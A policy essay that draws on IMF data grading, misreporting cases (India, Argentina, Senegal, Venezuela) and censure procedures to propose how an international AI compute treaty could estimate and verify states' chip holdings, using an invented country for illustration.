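Over the five years, the economy grew by about 71% according to the government and by about 30% according to staff. In a footnote, staff attribute the difference to inadequate methods behind the official data and say they used energy consumption, harvests and retail sales instead.

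This is one of the IMF's most useful practices for a compute treaty, because it lets staff dispute a figure without accusing a government of lying. Readers can also see the size of the disagreement, which they couldn't learn from a letter grade.

Staff could estimate compute from electricity in much the same way. Suppose grid data and satellite images suggest that Norvia's AI data centres draw 700 megawatts, and that each H100-equivalent needs between 1.3 and 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling (the numbers are invented). Norvia would then have between about 467,000 and 538,000 H100-equivalents. Staff would have good reason to question the official figure of 450,000, which is below this range. But they would need better evidence to conclude that Norvia had crossed the threshold of 500,000, because the range includes values on both sides of it.

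### Why staff graded generously

Before the present system, IMF staff gave each country's data one overall grade: adequate, broadly adequate, or seriously deficient. The IEO, the IMF's evaluation office, found in 2016 that staff were giving better grades than the data deserved. More than 85% of country teams had rated their country's data adequate or broadly adequate. The IMF's manual attributes this figure to the 2016 evaluation but dates it to 2022, so either the year or the attribution must be wrong, and the figure is only a rough guide to the old grades.

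The evaluators gave several reasons. Teams paid too little attention to data quality, and they worried that a poor grade would damage their relationship with the government. It would also undermine their own work, because they would be forecasting growth to a tenth of a percentage point after calling the national accounts unreliable. Governments and the Board largely ignored the old statistical appendix, so a team that graded honestly took a risk for little benefit.

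The manual warns that generous grades can mislead a country's people and other governments, and can lead staff to recommend policies that delay necessary changes.

The new system makes overly generous grades harder to hide. Staff have to answer specific questions, give reasons, and publish the grade for each sector, and the Statistics Department shows them the grades of similar countries. But the same team still advises the government and grades its data, and the Statistics Department reviews the data annexes of only some countries. Staff also can't grade faults they don't know about, and they missed Senegal's hidden debts for years.

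A poor IMF grade carries no penalty in itself, and countries with a C or a D get priority for technical assistance, which should make honest grading easier. If a poor compute grade led to inspections or restrictions on chip imports, governments would lobby much harder against it. A treaty body should therefore give the grading to a separate unit whose staff do not negotiate with the country or depend on its goodwill for their next visit.

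### India's C for national accounts

India, a large member, publicly received a poor grade for its main economic statistics. IMF staff gave its national accounts a C in both the 2024 and 2025 consultations. The Board considered both reports in 2025, nine months apart, because of the timetable.

Scroll.in's *India’s GDP, other national accounts data given ‘C’ grade by IMF* lists the reasons IMF staff gave for the grade in 2025. The data appeared often enough and on time, but India was still using 2011–12 as its base year. It had no producer price index, so it used wholesale prices to adjust growth for inflation. Its production and spending measures of GDP should give the same total but sometimes differed by a lot, possibly because the data covered spending and informal businesses poorly. India also published no seasonally adjusted data.

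Staff also objected to "single deflation", which adjusts a firm's output and inputs with one price index. Suppose a factory sells goods worth 100 and uses inputs worth 60, so it adds 40 in value. The next year it makes the same goods at the same price, but its inputs cost only 54, so value added rises to 46. If statisticians adjust output and inputs separately, they find that real value added is still 40. Under single deflation, they apply the unchanged output price to the whole 46 and report 15% growth, even though the factory produced nothing extra. This method can therefore make growth look too strong when oil and other inputs become cheaper, and too weak when they become more expensive.

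Compute statistics could go wrong in a similar way if an office used an old conversion table. If it counted 100,000 new chips as one H100 each when each was 2.3 times as fast as an H100, it would miss 130,000 H100-equivalents even though its chip count was correct.

India's overall grade was B. *Why IMF says India's GDP data is C-grade* (Shanmugam 2025) reports that prices, external statistics, government finance, and money and banking all received a B. The single C, for GDP data, left the median at B, and staff did not use their judgement to choose a lower overall grade. GDP is arguably the most important figure in the report, because the deficit and the debt are measured as shares of it.

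The overall B also makes the new system look less severe than the headlines suggested, because B means "broadly adequate", the same verdict India had received since 2017. Vajiram & Ravi's *IMF C-Grade for India's GDP Data*, a guide for exam candidates, describes a gradual decline in confidence, but the only drop in the earlier verdicts it lists is from "adequate" in 2016 to "broadly adequate" from 2017 to 2023. The new system did let readers see the C for national accounts behind the overall grade.

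The Board criticised India's data more mildly than the IMF's staff had. In the Board's conclusions, which the IMF (2025) published five days after the meeting, directors commended India's very strong economic performance and added that better data would be valuable. India agreed to let the IMF publish the staff report, so anyone could read the C grade in the annex.

India was already working on the problem. Policy Circle's *India’s national accounts data need urgent reforms after IMF snub* reported plans for a new series in February 2026, with 2022–23 as the base year. By September 2026 the government had also added new indices of industrial production and producer prices, which the IMF expected to make the estimates more accurate. But Business Standard's *IMF underscores resilience of the Indian economy despite energy price shock* (2026) describes a continuing debate about the credibility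 of the latest release, which put growth at 7.8%.

In October 2026 the IMF defended the new method as consistent with best practice, according to The New Indian Express' *IMF backs India's updated GDP methodology, calls revision 'welcome development'* (2026). Officials made the comment at a press briefing, and it did not change the grade. The next consultation had still not taken place by mid-November, according to The New Indian Express' *India needs productivity push, private investment to achieve 6.8% growth potential* (2026). India's latest grade was therefore a year old and applied to methods that India had since changed.

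The grades may have strengthened the case for reform, but they don't fully explain it, because the new series was already in preparation when staff gave the second C. A compute grade that stayed fixed for a year whatever changed would be a poor guide. The treaty body should review a state's grade whenever the state adopts a new method, and print the date of the evidence beside the grade.

### When a large member resists

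A consultation needs a willing government and a Board prepared to discuss it. Under surveillance rules the IMF adopted in June 2007, staff were expected to say whether a member's currency was "fundamentally misaligned". China's currency was the obvious candidate for that label, and China objected. The Board had completed a consultation with China in July 2006 but, because of the dispute, did not complete another until July 2009, a few weeks after the IMF dropped the requirement to use the label.

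Other members can also obstruct a consultation. In September 2024, after several European governments protested, the IMF postponed what would have been its first consultation with Russia since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia's representative at the IMF gave a technical reason for the delay, saying the mission was not ready.

Members still have to supply data when a consultation is late, and under the manual, staff should keep monitoring whether they do. But without a staff report, the country gets no new grade and the public doesn't get the staff's account of what is wrong with the figures.

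The precedent with China is worrying for a compute treaty, because a grade is a label that a government could object to in the same way. If the treaty body gave China or the United States a D, that government could refuse the next visit until the body softened its language. The body would find this pressure hard to resist, since it would probably depend on both governments for money, intelligence and access to data centres.

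The treaty could reduce what a state gains by refusing to receive staff. Staff would publish an estimate for every state on a fixed date regardless, and would note any refusal beside the figure. The treaty's text would have to make publication automatic. If publication needed a vote in a governing council where the United States and China each had a veto, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, either could block a report about itself. The treaty body could also review the two countries at the same time and release both reports on the same day, so that neither had to accept public criticism first.

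If reports were published automatically, a state that feared an embarrassing one might tell the treaty body less. Governments speak more freely to IMF staff when they have some control over what appears in public. States could still ask the body to remove locations and commercial secrets, much as IMF members can ask for deletions, but the total, the staff estimate and the grade would have to stay in the published report.

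### What a compute consultation would contain

The treaty body could finish a consultation in about five weeks, because it would have only one main statistic to review.

| Stage | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Staff make their own estimate from chip sales, trade records and electricity use, and send the state a list of questions | 2 weeks |
| Visit | Staff meet the statistical office, data centre operators, chip suppliers and electricity companies | 1 week |
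| Comments | The state corrects factual errors and replies to the findings | 1 week |
| Publication | The governing council receives the full report, and the public receives a version without locations | 1 week |

The central task would be to check that the stock of chips agrees with the flows in and out of the country:

closing stock = opening stock + deliveries − exports − retirements.

Suppose Norvia and the treaty body agree that the country started the year with 300,000 H100-equivalents, exported 10,000 and retired 30,000. Norvia reports deliveries of 190,000, which gives its official total of 450,000. But the chip suppliers' records show deliveries of 260,000, which gives 520,000. Staff would raise the 70,000 difference in the talks. Norvia might admit that it had left out its military and leased chips. Or it might produce shipping records to prove that some of the chips had gone on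 to another country, in which case staff would check whether that country had counted them.

IMF staff similarly check whether the growth of a government's debt matches the deficits it has reported, and treat a large unexplained difference as a sign that something is missing. The method works only if the opening stock is right. If Norvia had hidden 50,000 chips before the first review, both calculations would omit them, so the first consultation would have to include a physical count of the chips at the largest sites, at least.

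Staff would also ask about the next twelve months of chip orders, recent training runs above the treaty's limits, and the faults they had found the year before. Their report on Norvia would print the official figure of 450,000 beside their own figure of 520,000, explain the difference, and give a D for coverage. It would state separately whether the evidence was strong enough to place Norvia above 500,000.

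A yearly review would be frequent enough only for states well below a threshold. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a state with 200,000 H100-equivalents would reach a threshold of 500,000 in one year. The treaty body could therefore review states below 40% of the threshold once a year and states above that level every quarter, when each new total came out.

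## Detecting false figures: Argentina and Senegal

A yearly review is of little use if nobody notices that a figure is false. In Argentina, people doubted the official inflation rate within weeks of the government taking over the statistics office in January 2007, and economists could soon measure the error by checking prices themselves. In Senegal, the government left billions of dollars of debt out of its accounts for about five years, and the IMF learned the true total only after an election brought in a new government.

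### The takeover of Argentina's statistics office

Inflation in Argentina passed 12% in 2006 despite subsidies and price controls. The figure was politically sensitive because the country had suffered two bouts of hyperinflation in the late 1980s. As Cavallo (2013) recounts in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, the government took direct control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, and fired the people responsible for the consumer price index.

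*Alegato Causa N° 5197/2007 Manipulación de datos en el INDEC*, the prosecutors' outline of their case against the officials involved, describes the first weeks (Luciani and Ipohorski Lenkiewicz, 2024). INDEC updated its estimate of the month's inflation every week, and in the third week of January 2007 it was 2.1%. The estimate fell to 1.5% after Beatriz Paglieri, an ally of the trade official Guillermo Moreno, arrived at INDEC, and then to 1.1% after Graciela Bevacqua, who headed the index, and a senior colleague lost their posts. The prosecutors allege that the new managers had caps on price increases built into INDEC's software.

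Small changes to a monthly rate add up over a year. Bevacqua said Moreno had wanted her to drop the decimals instead of rounding them, according to The Economist's *Argentina’s inflation problem* (2012). Monthly inflation of 1.9%, about 25% a year, would have become 1%, or less than 13% a year.

INDEC also changed where its prices came from. In February 2007, La Nación's *Acusan al Gobierno de manipular datos del Indec* reported complaints that the government had altered the measurement of health and tourism costs. Berumen and Beker's *Argentina. An update on credibility in CPI and other Official Statistics* cites a University of Buenos Aires report that found INDEC was accepting these prices from the health and tourism ministries instead of collecting them. INDEC also removed products from the index when their prices jumped, and its director defended this by saying that poor people stop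 buying them. A sound index allows for changes in what people buy, but it needs fixed rules for doing so.

From April 2008, INDEC no longer published the prices of individual products, so outsiders could not see which ones were wrong. In 2012 a union of its employees worked out the prices the official data implied. A kilogram of beef came to 11.92 pesos when shops charged 35, and bread came to 3.51 pesos when shops charged 7.

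The best evidence that INDEC's figures were false comes from economists who measured inflation independently, rather than from the courts. An appeals court upheld Moreno's conviction for abuse of authority in 2025, according to La Voz's *La Justicia confirmó la condena contra Guillermo Moreno por manipular datos*. The court found that he had pressed INDEC staff for confidential data and for changes in method, but refused to add a charge of falsifying public documents. El Cronista's *Tras fallo judicial a su favor, Moreno desafía a quienes descreían* reports that another court upheld INDEC's measurements in a lawsuit by an owner of inflation-linked bonds.

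The government tried to stop private consultants from publishing their estimates. In February 2011 several received letters that imposed fines and threatened prison. The targets included two research firms and Bevacqua, who had started her own price index. According to GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA*, the government relied on a law against publicity containing "inexactitudes" that might mislead consumers. Fines reached $100,000 each, and Berumen and Beker report that every private consultant stopped publishing. Some secretly passed their estimates to members of parliament, who released the average without naming the consultants.

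### Measuring inflation from supermarket websites

Cavallo measured prices in a way the government could not block. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software recorded the price of every product on supermarket websites each day. It covered two supermarkets in Argentina and one each in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, with an average of about 20,000 products per supermarket.

To build an index, he first took the geometric mean of the price changes within a category such as milk. If one carton rose by 21% and another stayed the same, the average change was √(1.21 × 1.00) = 1.10, or 10%. Multiplying the daily changes together gave an index I for each category. He then combined the categories using the government's own weights, w:

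S = Σ (wⱼ / W) × Iⱼ,

where W is the total weight of the categories that the supermarket sold. Since the weights were official, a gap between this index and the official one for the same goods had to come mainly from the prices.

The method worked in the other four countries. In Chile, annual inflation averaged 3.00% online and 3.19% in the official data, and in Venezuela the figures were 27.43% and 29.38%. In Argentina, inflation averaged 20.14% online but 8.38% in the official data. Over the whole period, Argentine prices more than doubled online but rose by only 35% according to INDEC.

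Cavallo tested several innocent explanations for the gap. To check whether the supermarket was unusual, he looked at a small online shop for wealthy customers, and its prices also rose far faster than the official rate. INDEC's director had argued that the index should reflect the prices retailers had agreed with the government, so Cavallo built an index from the 597 products that had been under price controls at some point. It rose about as fast as his other indexes. He also used the published weights to recreate the official basket of 45 basic foods used to measure extreme poverty. Its cost rose by 91% online and by 31% in the official data. His main index left out about half of the official one, including most services, so it could not establish the exact overall inflation rate.

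Cavallo could closely reproduce the official index by dividing the inflation he measured online by three. He suspected that officials simply changed the total at the end, when only a handful of people would see it. The prosecutors' account of caps in the software suggests that officials also interfered earlier in the process, at least in January 2007.

Other measurements agreed that the official rate was far too low:

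| Source | Period | Its figure | INDEC's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former INDEC staff | 2007 | 22% | 8.5% |
| PriceStats, a company that uses online prices | Year to early 2012 | 24.4% | 9.7% |
| Neighbourhood price index | One month, April 2012 | 4.58% | 0.8% |

MercoPress' *Argentina's statistics reliability again on the spotlight* (2008) reports that the former staff published their estimate on the first anniversary of the takeover. For the neighbourhood index, almost 100 women from 20 poor districts around Buenos Aires collected food prices from 330 shops each month. Provincial statistical offices also found inflation two to three times as high as INDEC did. These offices were easier to silence than a foreign website because the provinces relied on money from the central government. Seven of them announced that they would stop publishing.

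INDEC's own figures also implied an implausible rise in real wages. It reported that in 2011 prices rose 9.5% and wages rose 29.4%, which would mean that wages bought about 18% more than a year earlier. Even by the official count, the economy grew only 8.9%.

### Rebuilding the growth figures

Gross domestic product (GDP) can't be collected from websites, so checking growth took more work. Coremberg (2014), in *Measuring Argentina's GDP Growth*, rebuilt the national accounts industry by industry, using the methods Argentina's statisticians used before the takeover. The rebuilt series closely matched the official one from 1993 to 2007, but then the two diverged. Between 2007 and 2012, the economy grew by 29.4% according to the government and by 15.9% according to Coremberg, or about 5.3% and 3.0% a year.

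Cavallo made a cruder estimate by adjusting the official value of output with his supermarket index. He found growth of 0.5% in the year to March 2011, when the government reported about 10%. He treated the result as a lower bound, since supermarket prices are a poor guide to the price of machinery or exports. Coremberg attributes the overstated growth to the abandonment of the old methods, not to the false consumer price index. Coremberg's estimate is better because he reproduced the official method and showed that it worked for the years before 2007. Coremberg (2017) reports in *Argentina Was Not the Productivity and Economic Growth Champion of Latin America* that the next government's estimates also supported his finding.

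Prices were easy to check because shops can't sell without showing them to customers, so anyone can sample them. Ramírez Muñoz de Toro, Uriarte and colleagues built a similar online index at an Argentine university. *Measuring inflation in Argentina* (2019) puts its cost at a thousandth of that of a traditional index.

But outside measurement did not make the government correct its figures. INDEC kept publishing false ones after the IMF censured Argentina in 2013, and reform came only under a new government, which declared a statistical emergency in 2016. Political pressure on the index has since returned in a milder form. In February 2026 INDEC was about to replace a basket of goods that dated from 2004. The government postponed the change until inflation had fallen further, and the head of INDEC resigned, according to the American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI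 situation* (2026). MercoPress (2026) reported speculation that the new basket would have shown higher inflation. The dispute was over an outdated method, and the new one had been public long enough that people noticed the delay at once.

### Senegal's hidden debt

Government debt is much harder to sample. A loan is a contract between a ministry and a lender, and an outsider who finds some of these contracts cannot tell whether there are others.

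Bassirou Diomaye Faye became president of Senegal in April 2024 and asked the Court of Auditors, the body that examines the state's accounts, to review the years since 2019. The auditors reported in February 2025 that government debt had been 99.7% of GDP at the end of 2023, not the 74% the previous government had reported. According to Afrique XXI's *Senegal’s Hidden Debt and the IMF’s Blind Spots*, they found bank loans outside the budget, incomplete records of signed loans, and deficits far larger than the published ones.

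Later audits raised the total. The IMF now estimates that more than $11 billion of debt was misreported as of the end of 2023, and some analysts put the figure at $13 billion, according to Reuters' *Senegal agrees to restore 'debt sustainability' in return for IMF programme* (2026). By the end of 2024, Senegal's total debt had reached 132% of GDP.

The government's own slides for its creditors, the Republic of Senegal's *First presentation under the IMF's Good Offices* (2026), give about 112% for the same date. The ratio is lower because Senegal has revised its estimate of GDP upwards, by 20% for 2025, not because it had repaid debt. Dividing 132% by 1.2 gives 110%. Using the revised GDP, the 2024 deficit was 11.7% of GDP, compared with the 3.4% planned in the original budget.

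The IMF was lending to Senegal during these years and approved a $1.8 billion programme in June 2023. Its staff therefore had far more contact with the finance ministry than they would have in an ordinary yearly review.

### Whether the IMF should have noticed

Edward Gemayel, who led the IMF's work on Senegal, spoke of shared responsibility in March 2025 but added, "We are not auditors." He said staff could not have suspected the underreporting. In its *Frequently Asked Questions on Senegal*, the IMF says it relies on data from national authorities.

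The IMF's critics reply that staff could have seen that something was wrong without an audit. Martin Kessler, who runs the Finance for Development Lab, compared the loans Senegal signed between 2018 and 2023, which came to 84% of GDP, with the money lenders paid out, which came to 51%. Some gap is normal because lenders often pay for large projects in stages, but Kessler thinks this one was large enough to be a warning. He made the comparison in December 2025, when people already knew what to look for.

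Peter Doyle, a former senior IMF official, and the economist Ndongo Samba Sylla argue that borrowed money leaves traces in bank accounts, imports and construction when a government spends it. They say that to miss borrowing worth more than 20% of GDP, IMF staff would have had to lose track of the money in several sets of accounts on every visit for five years. One anonymous source told Afrique XXI that some staff did notice and that at least one senior official ignored them. The IMF denies that politics influenced its decisions, and Afrique XXI found no evidence that the IMF had knowingly hidden anything.

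The critics are probably right that staff should have asked more questions, but the usual comparison of debt growth with reported deficits would not have helped much. Suppose a government borrows 60 and spends it, but reports a deficit of 40 and new debt of 40. The two figures match even though both are wrong. Senegal understated both its deficits and its debt. A state could pass the equivalent check for compute by leaving the same chips out of both its reported deliveries and its reported total. Only outside records, from Senegal's lenders or from chip suppliers, would expose such omissions.

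### Waiver or repayment

The IMF froze the $1.8 billion programme in late 2024, when the hidden debt first became known and before the Court of Auditors published its report. It also opened a misreporting case. A country that has drawn IMF loans based on false information may have to repay them early, unless the Executive Board grants a waiver. The IMF made Mauritania repay in the 2000s, but it has not demanded immediate repayment from Senegal.

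Early repayment would punish the government that revealed the debt for what its predecessor did, which might lead future governments to keep such debts secret. A waiver makes disclosure safer, but it also lets a country borrow on false figures and keep the money. As a compromise, the IMF requires Senegal to deal with the causes of the misreporting before the Board decides, for example by putting one office in charge of all government debt and auditing unpaid bills.

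On 1 September 2026, IMF staff and Senegal's government agreed on a new three-year loan of $2.2 billion. Senegal also asked its foreign creditors to restructure its debt, and its international bonds fell below half their face value. The agreement was only a staff recommendation and still needed the Board's approval and assurances of financing, as allAfrica's *Senegal and IMF Strike $2.2bn Deal, Two Years After Debt Scandal* (2026) reported.

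By mid-September, the Board had set no date for a decision (Boechat, 2026, *Senegal pushes for IMF approval of $2.2bn loan as Faye meets Georgieva*). It had still not approved the loan on 12 November. *IMF Says Senegal Must Finish Budget for Loan* (Ncube, 2026) reported that Senegal first had to complete its budget framework, fix the hidden-debt problems and secure money from other partners. The waiver was therefore still undecided 21 months after the audit.

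Senegal's case is not a very encouraging precedent for compute. Faye could blame the hidden debt on his predecessor, and he had to repay it whether or not he disclosed it. A new government that discovered undeclared chips would inherit something useful, and declaring them might move its country into a stricter tier. A compute treaty should therefore give governments a period to declare inherited chips without penalty.

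### What outsiders can see of compute

Compute shares a feature with each case. Large data centres are hard to hide, like the supermarkets in Argentina, but information about the chips inside them is private, like Senegal's loan contracts.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large buildings, cooling equipment and new construction | The number and type of chips, and data centres inside older buildings |
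| Power use | Roughly how many chips could be running | Chips in storage, and small sites that use no more power than a factory |
| Company accounts | How much listed companies spend on hardware | Which country the hardware is in, and anything that armed forces or private companies buy |
| Chip sales, from chipmakers and customs | How many chips went to a country's buyers | Smuggled or resold chips, and secret domestic production |

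Leased chips mainly complicate counts by owner or user. Norvia, the invented country that reports 450,000 H100-equivalents but has 520,000, leaves out 30,000 that its data centres lease. An estimate based on electricity would include those chips because they draw power, but it couldn't show who was using them.

Military chips may be harder to find, because they can run on a closed base with its own generators. Dispersed chips are hard to find even on the public grid. If Norvia spread 70,000 H100-equivalents across 50 sites, and each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, every site would draw about 2 megawatts. An analyst looking at satellite images or electricity records would have little reason to pick out those sites from other buildings that use as much power.

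Larger lies are also easier to detect. INDEC reported about 42% of the inflation that Cavallo measured, so he didn't need great precision to expose it. If Norvia had lied on the same scale, it would have declared about 216,000 H100-equivalents, far below the 467,000 to 538,000 that staff estimated from its power use. But Norvia declared 450,000, which is only 4% below the bottom of that range. The staff assumed that each H100-equivalent needs at most 1.5 kilowatts. If the true number were 1.56, the same 700 megawatts would support only about 449,000, and Norvia's false figure would look correct.

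False price statistics also become easier to detect over time, because the errors accumulate. INDEC had to understate inflation every month, and its price level eventually became plainly absurd. Norvia, by contrast, only has to hide its chips once. If its true total grew 2.5-fold to 1.3 million while the number of hidden chips stayed at 70,000, their share of the total would fall from 13% to about 5%.

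Cavallo tested his method in countries with more credible statistics before he relied on it in Argentina. The treaty body could narrow its margin of error in a similar way, by comparing power use with chip counts at data centres where it had already checked the hardware and then applying the result elsewhere. It would need to repeat these checks regularly, because each generation of chips uses power differently.

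The treaty would also need to protect outside analysts. A government that disliked their estimates could prosecute people for publishing satellite images or classify its electricity data, much as INDEC stopped publishing product prices. The treaty could forbid both, though estimates would be safest if the analysts and their data were outside the country.

### Inspection or statistical checks

The usual model for inspecting compute is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its checks on declared material were not enough in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites until the 1991 Gulf War. States then agreed on the Additional Protocol in 1997. Those that accept it give the IAEA more information and wider access, including to places they have not declared.

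Advocates of inspection can point out that a small amount of hidden compute may matter a great deal. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues within about three days. Those chips would be less than 2% of Norvia's total, and no estimate from power use or company accounts is accurate enough to reveal a gap that small. Inspectors inside a building can count the chips, and with the right equipment they might also be able to check what the chips have been used for.

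Inspection has its own limits. Inspectors can swab a building for traces of nuclear material, but a chip that has been removed leaves no comparable trace. Companies would worry about their trade secrets, and governments would resist visits to military sites. Inspectors would also still need satellite images and sales records to know where to go.

Statistical checks don't require anyone's consent. Argentina's government refused to cooperate, fired its own experts and fined private ones, but outsiders still knew roughly what inflation was. If a treaty's tiers are broad and change slowly, a rough figure for compute may be good enough. A state that was placed in the wrong tier for a few months might pay the wrong contribution or report too seldom, and the treaty body could correct that later.

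Suppose the tiers start at 100,000, 1 million and 10 million H100-equivalents, and outside estimates can be wrong by up to 15% in either direction. An estimate could put a state on the wrong side of the 1 million threshold only if its true total were between about 870,000 (1 million ÷ 1.15) and 1.18 million (1 million ÷ 0.85). A state whose compute grew 2.5-fold a year would pass through that range in

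ln(1.18 / 0.87) / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.33 years,

or about four months. It would take about two and a half years to cross the whole tier. For most of that time, even a mediocre estimate would put it in the right place.

This argument depends on the errors in the estimates being accidental. A state that wanted to stay in a lower tier would put its extra chips where outsiders were least likely to find them, so the real error could be much larger than 15%. Broad tiers also increase the temptation to hide chips, because more of a state's obligations change at a single threshold.

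Statistical checks are therefore reasonable for deciding how often a state reports or how much it pays, but too weak for enforcing a ban on secret training runs, which needs inspectors. Most disputes would fall between these two cases, with a state's declared figure below a threshold and the outside estimate near or above it. Norvia's treaty handles such disputes badly because it admits inspectors only to states that have reached 500,000 H100-equivalents, so the treaty body cannot send them to check whether Norvia has. A better rule would allow a visit whenever the range of the outside estimate included the threshold, whatever the state had declared.

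## Acting on missing or false figures

When IMF staff suspect that a required figure is missing or false, they follow a set procedure that can end in the country's expulsion. The Executive Board has used it against Argentina, which supplied false figures, and Venezuela, which stopped supplying some. In both cases the Board issued a declaration of censure and went no further.

### From the first enquiry to expulsion

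The stages below come from the IMF's 2026 manual and the Board decision behind it.

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff enquiries | The country team asks the government to explain, and brings in the legal, statistics and policy departments if the problem remains after a month | 4 months |
| Engagement by management | Senior officials learn of the case, staff seek help from the country's representative on the Board, and a mission may visit | 6 months |
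| Letter | The Managing Director warns the government that a report to the Board will follow | About 2 months to send it, then at least 1 month for a reply |
| Board decision | The Board considers the report and decides whether the country has breached its duty | 90 days |
| Remedial actions | The Board tells the country what to supply or change | Normally up to 90 days for missing data |
| Statement of concern (optional) | The Board warns the country before censuring it | The Board chooses |
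| Declaration of censure | The Board declares publicly that the country has not complied | The Board may set a new deadline |
| Loss of access to loans | The country can no longer borrow from the IMF's general resources | At least 6 months before the next step |
| Suspension of votes | The country loses its voting and related rights | At least 6 months before the next step |
| Compulsory withdrawal | The IMF expels the country | |

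Staff can take longer than the usual twelve months before the letter if the facts are unclear or a war makes officials hard to reach, but the 18-month limit includes the time for a reply. They should move faster if a government refuses to hand over data it has, or if the false figures concern an IMF loan.

Under the capacity defence, the government gets the benefit of any doubt during the enquiries. After the letter, it must either convince the Managing Director that it was unable to do better or, if data were missing, supply them. If it does neither, the Managing Director must report it to the Board.

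The Board has much more freedom. It can ask for more facts, accept that the country lacked capacity, or find a breach and set a deadline for remedies. If the country misses the deadline, the Board may extend it, demand further remedies or issue a censure. Every later penalty is also optional. A government can influence the outcome by sending the Board its own list of remedies and dates before the meeting.

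Suppose the letter goes out after twelve months, the government has one month to reply, and the Board takes its full 90 days. If the Board then allows three months for remedies and another three after a censure, and moves to each later penalty as soon as it can, expulsion comes about 34 months after the first suspicion.

### Corrections and trivial errors

A government that has failed to send a figure can end the case by sending it, however late. Correcting a false figure ends the case only if the government lacked the capacity to get it right the first time. Without this rule, a government could lie until somebody caught it and lose nothing.

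If Norvia, the invented country, admitted that it had 520,000 H100-equivalents and not the 450,000 it reported, it would still be in breach under the IMF's rule. An ordinary revision, such as raising the total to 455,000 because one operator's return had arrived late, would not be a breach as long as Norvia followed the agreed practice for revisions.

The rule treats a missing report more leniently than a false one. Norvia could report nothing for two quarters, then close the case by sending the correct total. IMF staff are supposed to find out why a country is repeatedly late and tell the Board, but each late delivery still closes the case. In a compute treaty, the same rule would reward a state for withholding its figures just as it approached a threshold, unless the treaty treated states without a credible figure as above the threshold.

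A government that has already lied also has little reason to confess. The Board can reduce this problem by asking only for measures to prevent another breach once it has the correct data. A compute treaty could promise in advance to treat any state more lightly if it corrected its figure before the treaty body began asking questions.

The IMF has a separate rule for tiny errors in figures that serve as loan conditions. Its *Making the Misreporting Policies Less Onerous in De Minimis Cases* (2006) covers deviations too small to affect the assessment of a country's loan programme. In these cases, the country team can handle the correspondence in place of the Managing Director, the Board takes no further action, and the IMF does not publish the finding.

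The error still counts as a breach. According to the IMF's *Public Information Notice (PIN) No. 06/95* (2006), directors kept a "bright line" test, under which a country either meets a loan condition or misses it. Staff also proposed dropping the government's official reply in trivial cases, but more directors preferred to keep the existing policy.

A compute treaty could copy the IMF's definition, because that definition depends on an error's effect as well as its size. If the treaty's threshold is 500,000 H100-equivalents, an error of 1,000 hardly matters for a state that has reported 300,000, but it changes the obligations of a state that has reported 499,500.

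### Argentina's censure

The Board did not find Argentina in breach until four and a half years after the government took over INDEC, and the case lasted another five years and four months.

| Date | The Board's decision |
|---|---|
| July 2011 | Found Argentina in breach over consumer prices and gross domestic product (GDP) |
| 17 September 2012 | Issued a statement of concern |
| 1 February 2013 | Issued a declaration of censure, with a deadline of 29 September |
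| 9 December 2013 | Set new deadlines in March 2014, September 2014 and February 2015 |
| 3 June 2015 | Found progress but not full compliance, and allowed another year |
| 31 August 2016 | Accepted the new GDP figures but wanted more evidence on prices |
| 9 November 2016 | Lifted the censure |

The Board could have moved towards barring Argentina from loans when the September 2013 deadline passed. In its December statement, the IMF said that Argentina had not adopted the required measures but was planning a new national price index for early 2014 and working on its GDP figures. The Board therefore gave Argentina a new timetable.

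It is hard to show that the censure achieved much while the government that had falsified the figures remained in office. INDEC went on publishing false figures, which outsiders already distrusted. Argentina had repaid its IMF loans in 2006, so the threat of losing access to new ones put little immediate pressure on it. When the IMF (2016) lifted the censure, its Managing Director, Christine Lagarde, credited the "extraordinary efforts" of the new government, which had taken office in December 2015.

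Defenders of the procedure can point out that some of the work began earlier. The old government was preparing the new price index within ten months of the censure, and in June 2015 the IMF reported "material progress" since 2013. The timing is consistent with a response to the censure, but the government may have had other reasons to act. The Board may also have been glad to find progress, because it could then put off deciding on the next penalty.

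The procedure probably helped more after the new government took office. Argentina could work from an existing list of required actions, and IMF experts advised INDEC on its methods. In August 2016 the IMF still wanted to see how the new price index performed in practice, and it waited another ten weeks before lifting the censure. That decision gave the public, which had distrusted INDEC for almost a decade, an outside opinion that the figures met international standards.

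These accounts of progress come from the IMF, which has an interest in presenting its procedure as effective. Even by the IMF's account, Argentina did not fully comply after the censure until voters had replaced the government. A compute treaty could not rely on a change of government, especially in a country without competitive elections.

### Venezuela's missing data

In November 2017 the IMF (2017) found Venezuela in breach for failing to supply data on the finances of its social security institute and its trade with each partner country. The Board gave it six months to act. In May 2018 the IMF (2018) found that Venezuela had not carried out the remedies and had failed to supply several other items, and it censured the country.

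The Board censured Venezuela six months after finding it in breach, compared with about 19 months for Argentina. It is easier to prove that data are missing than that they are false, because nobody has to estimate the true figure first. For the same reason, a treaty body could act faster against a state that had submitted no chip register than against one that had left chips out of its register.

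In March 2019, before any further public step in the case, the IMF paused all dealings with Venezuela because its members disagreed about who was the country's legitimate government. bne IntelliNews' *IMF says leadership recognition needed before Venezuela can tap $4.9bn reserves* reports that the central bank stopped releasing inflation figures in October 2024, and that the country had not completed an Article IV consultation since 2004. IMF staff still briefed the Board on Venezuela's economy in February 2025, using public information (IMF, 2025).

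The IMF resumed dealings with Venezuela on 16 April 2026, after members with a majority of the votes had recognized acting president Delcy Rodríguez's administration as the country's government (IMF, 2026). Its first priority was to help Venezuela produce and supply the required data again. Any loan would depend on adequate data, but Venezuela could immediately use its own reserve assets at the IMF, worth about $4.9 billion (IMF, 2026). By July, Venezuela had drawn $346 million to rebuild after earthquakes (Martinez, 2026, *Venezuela Unfreezes $346M in IMF Reserves After Quakes*).

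By September Venezuela had begun to share economic figures and the IMF was considering an office in Caracas, according to CiudadCCS's *Fondo Monetario Internacional contempla abrir oficina en Venezuela*. The next month, La República's *El FMI utilizará algunos datos oficiales venezolanos en su informe de perspectivas* (2026) reported that the IMF would use some official Venezuelan figures in its economic outlook.

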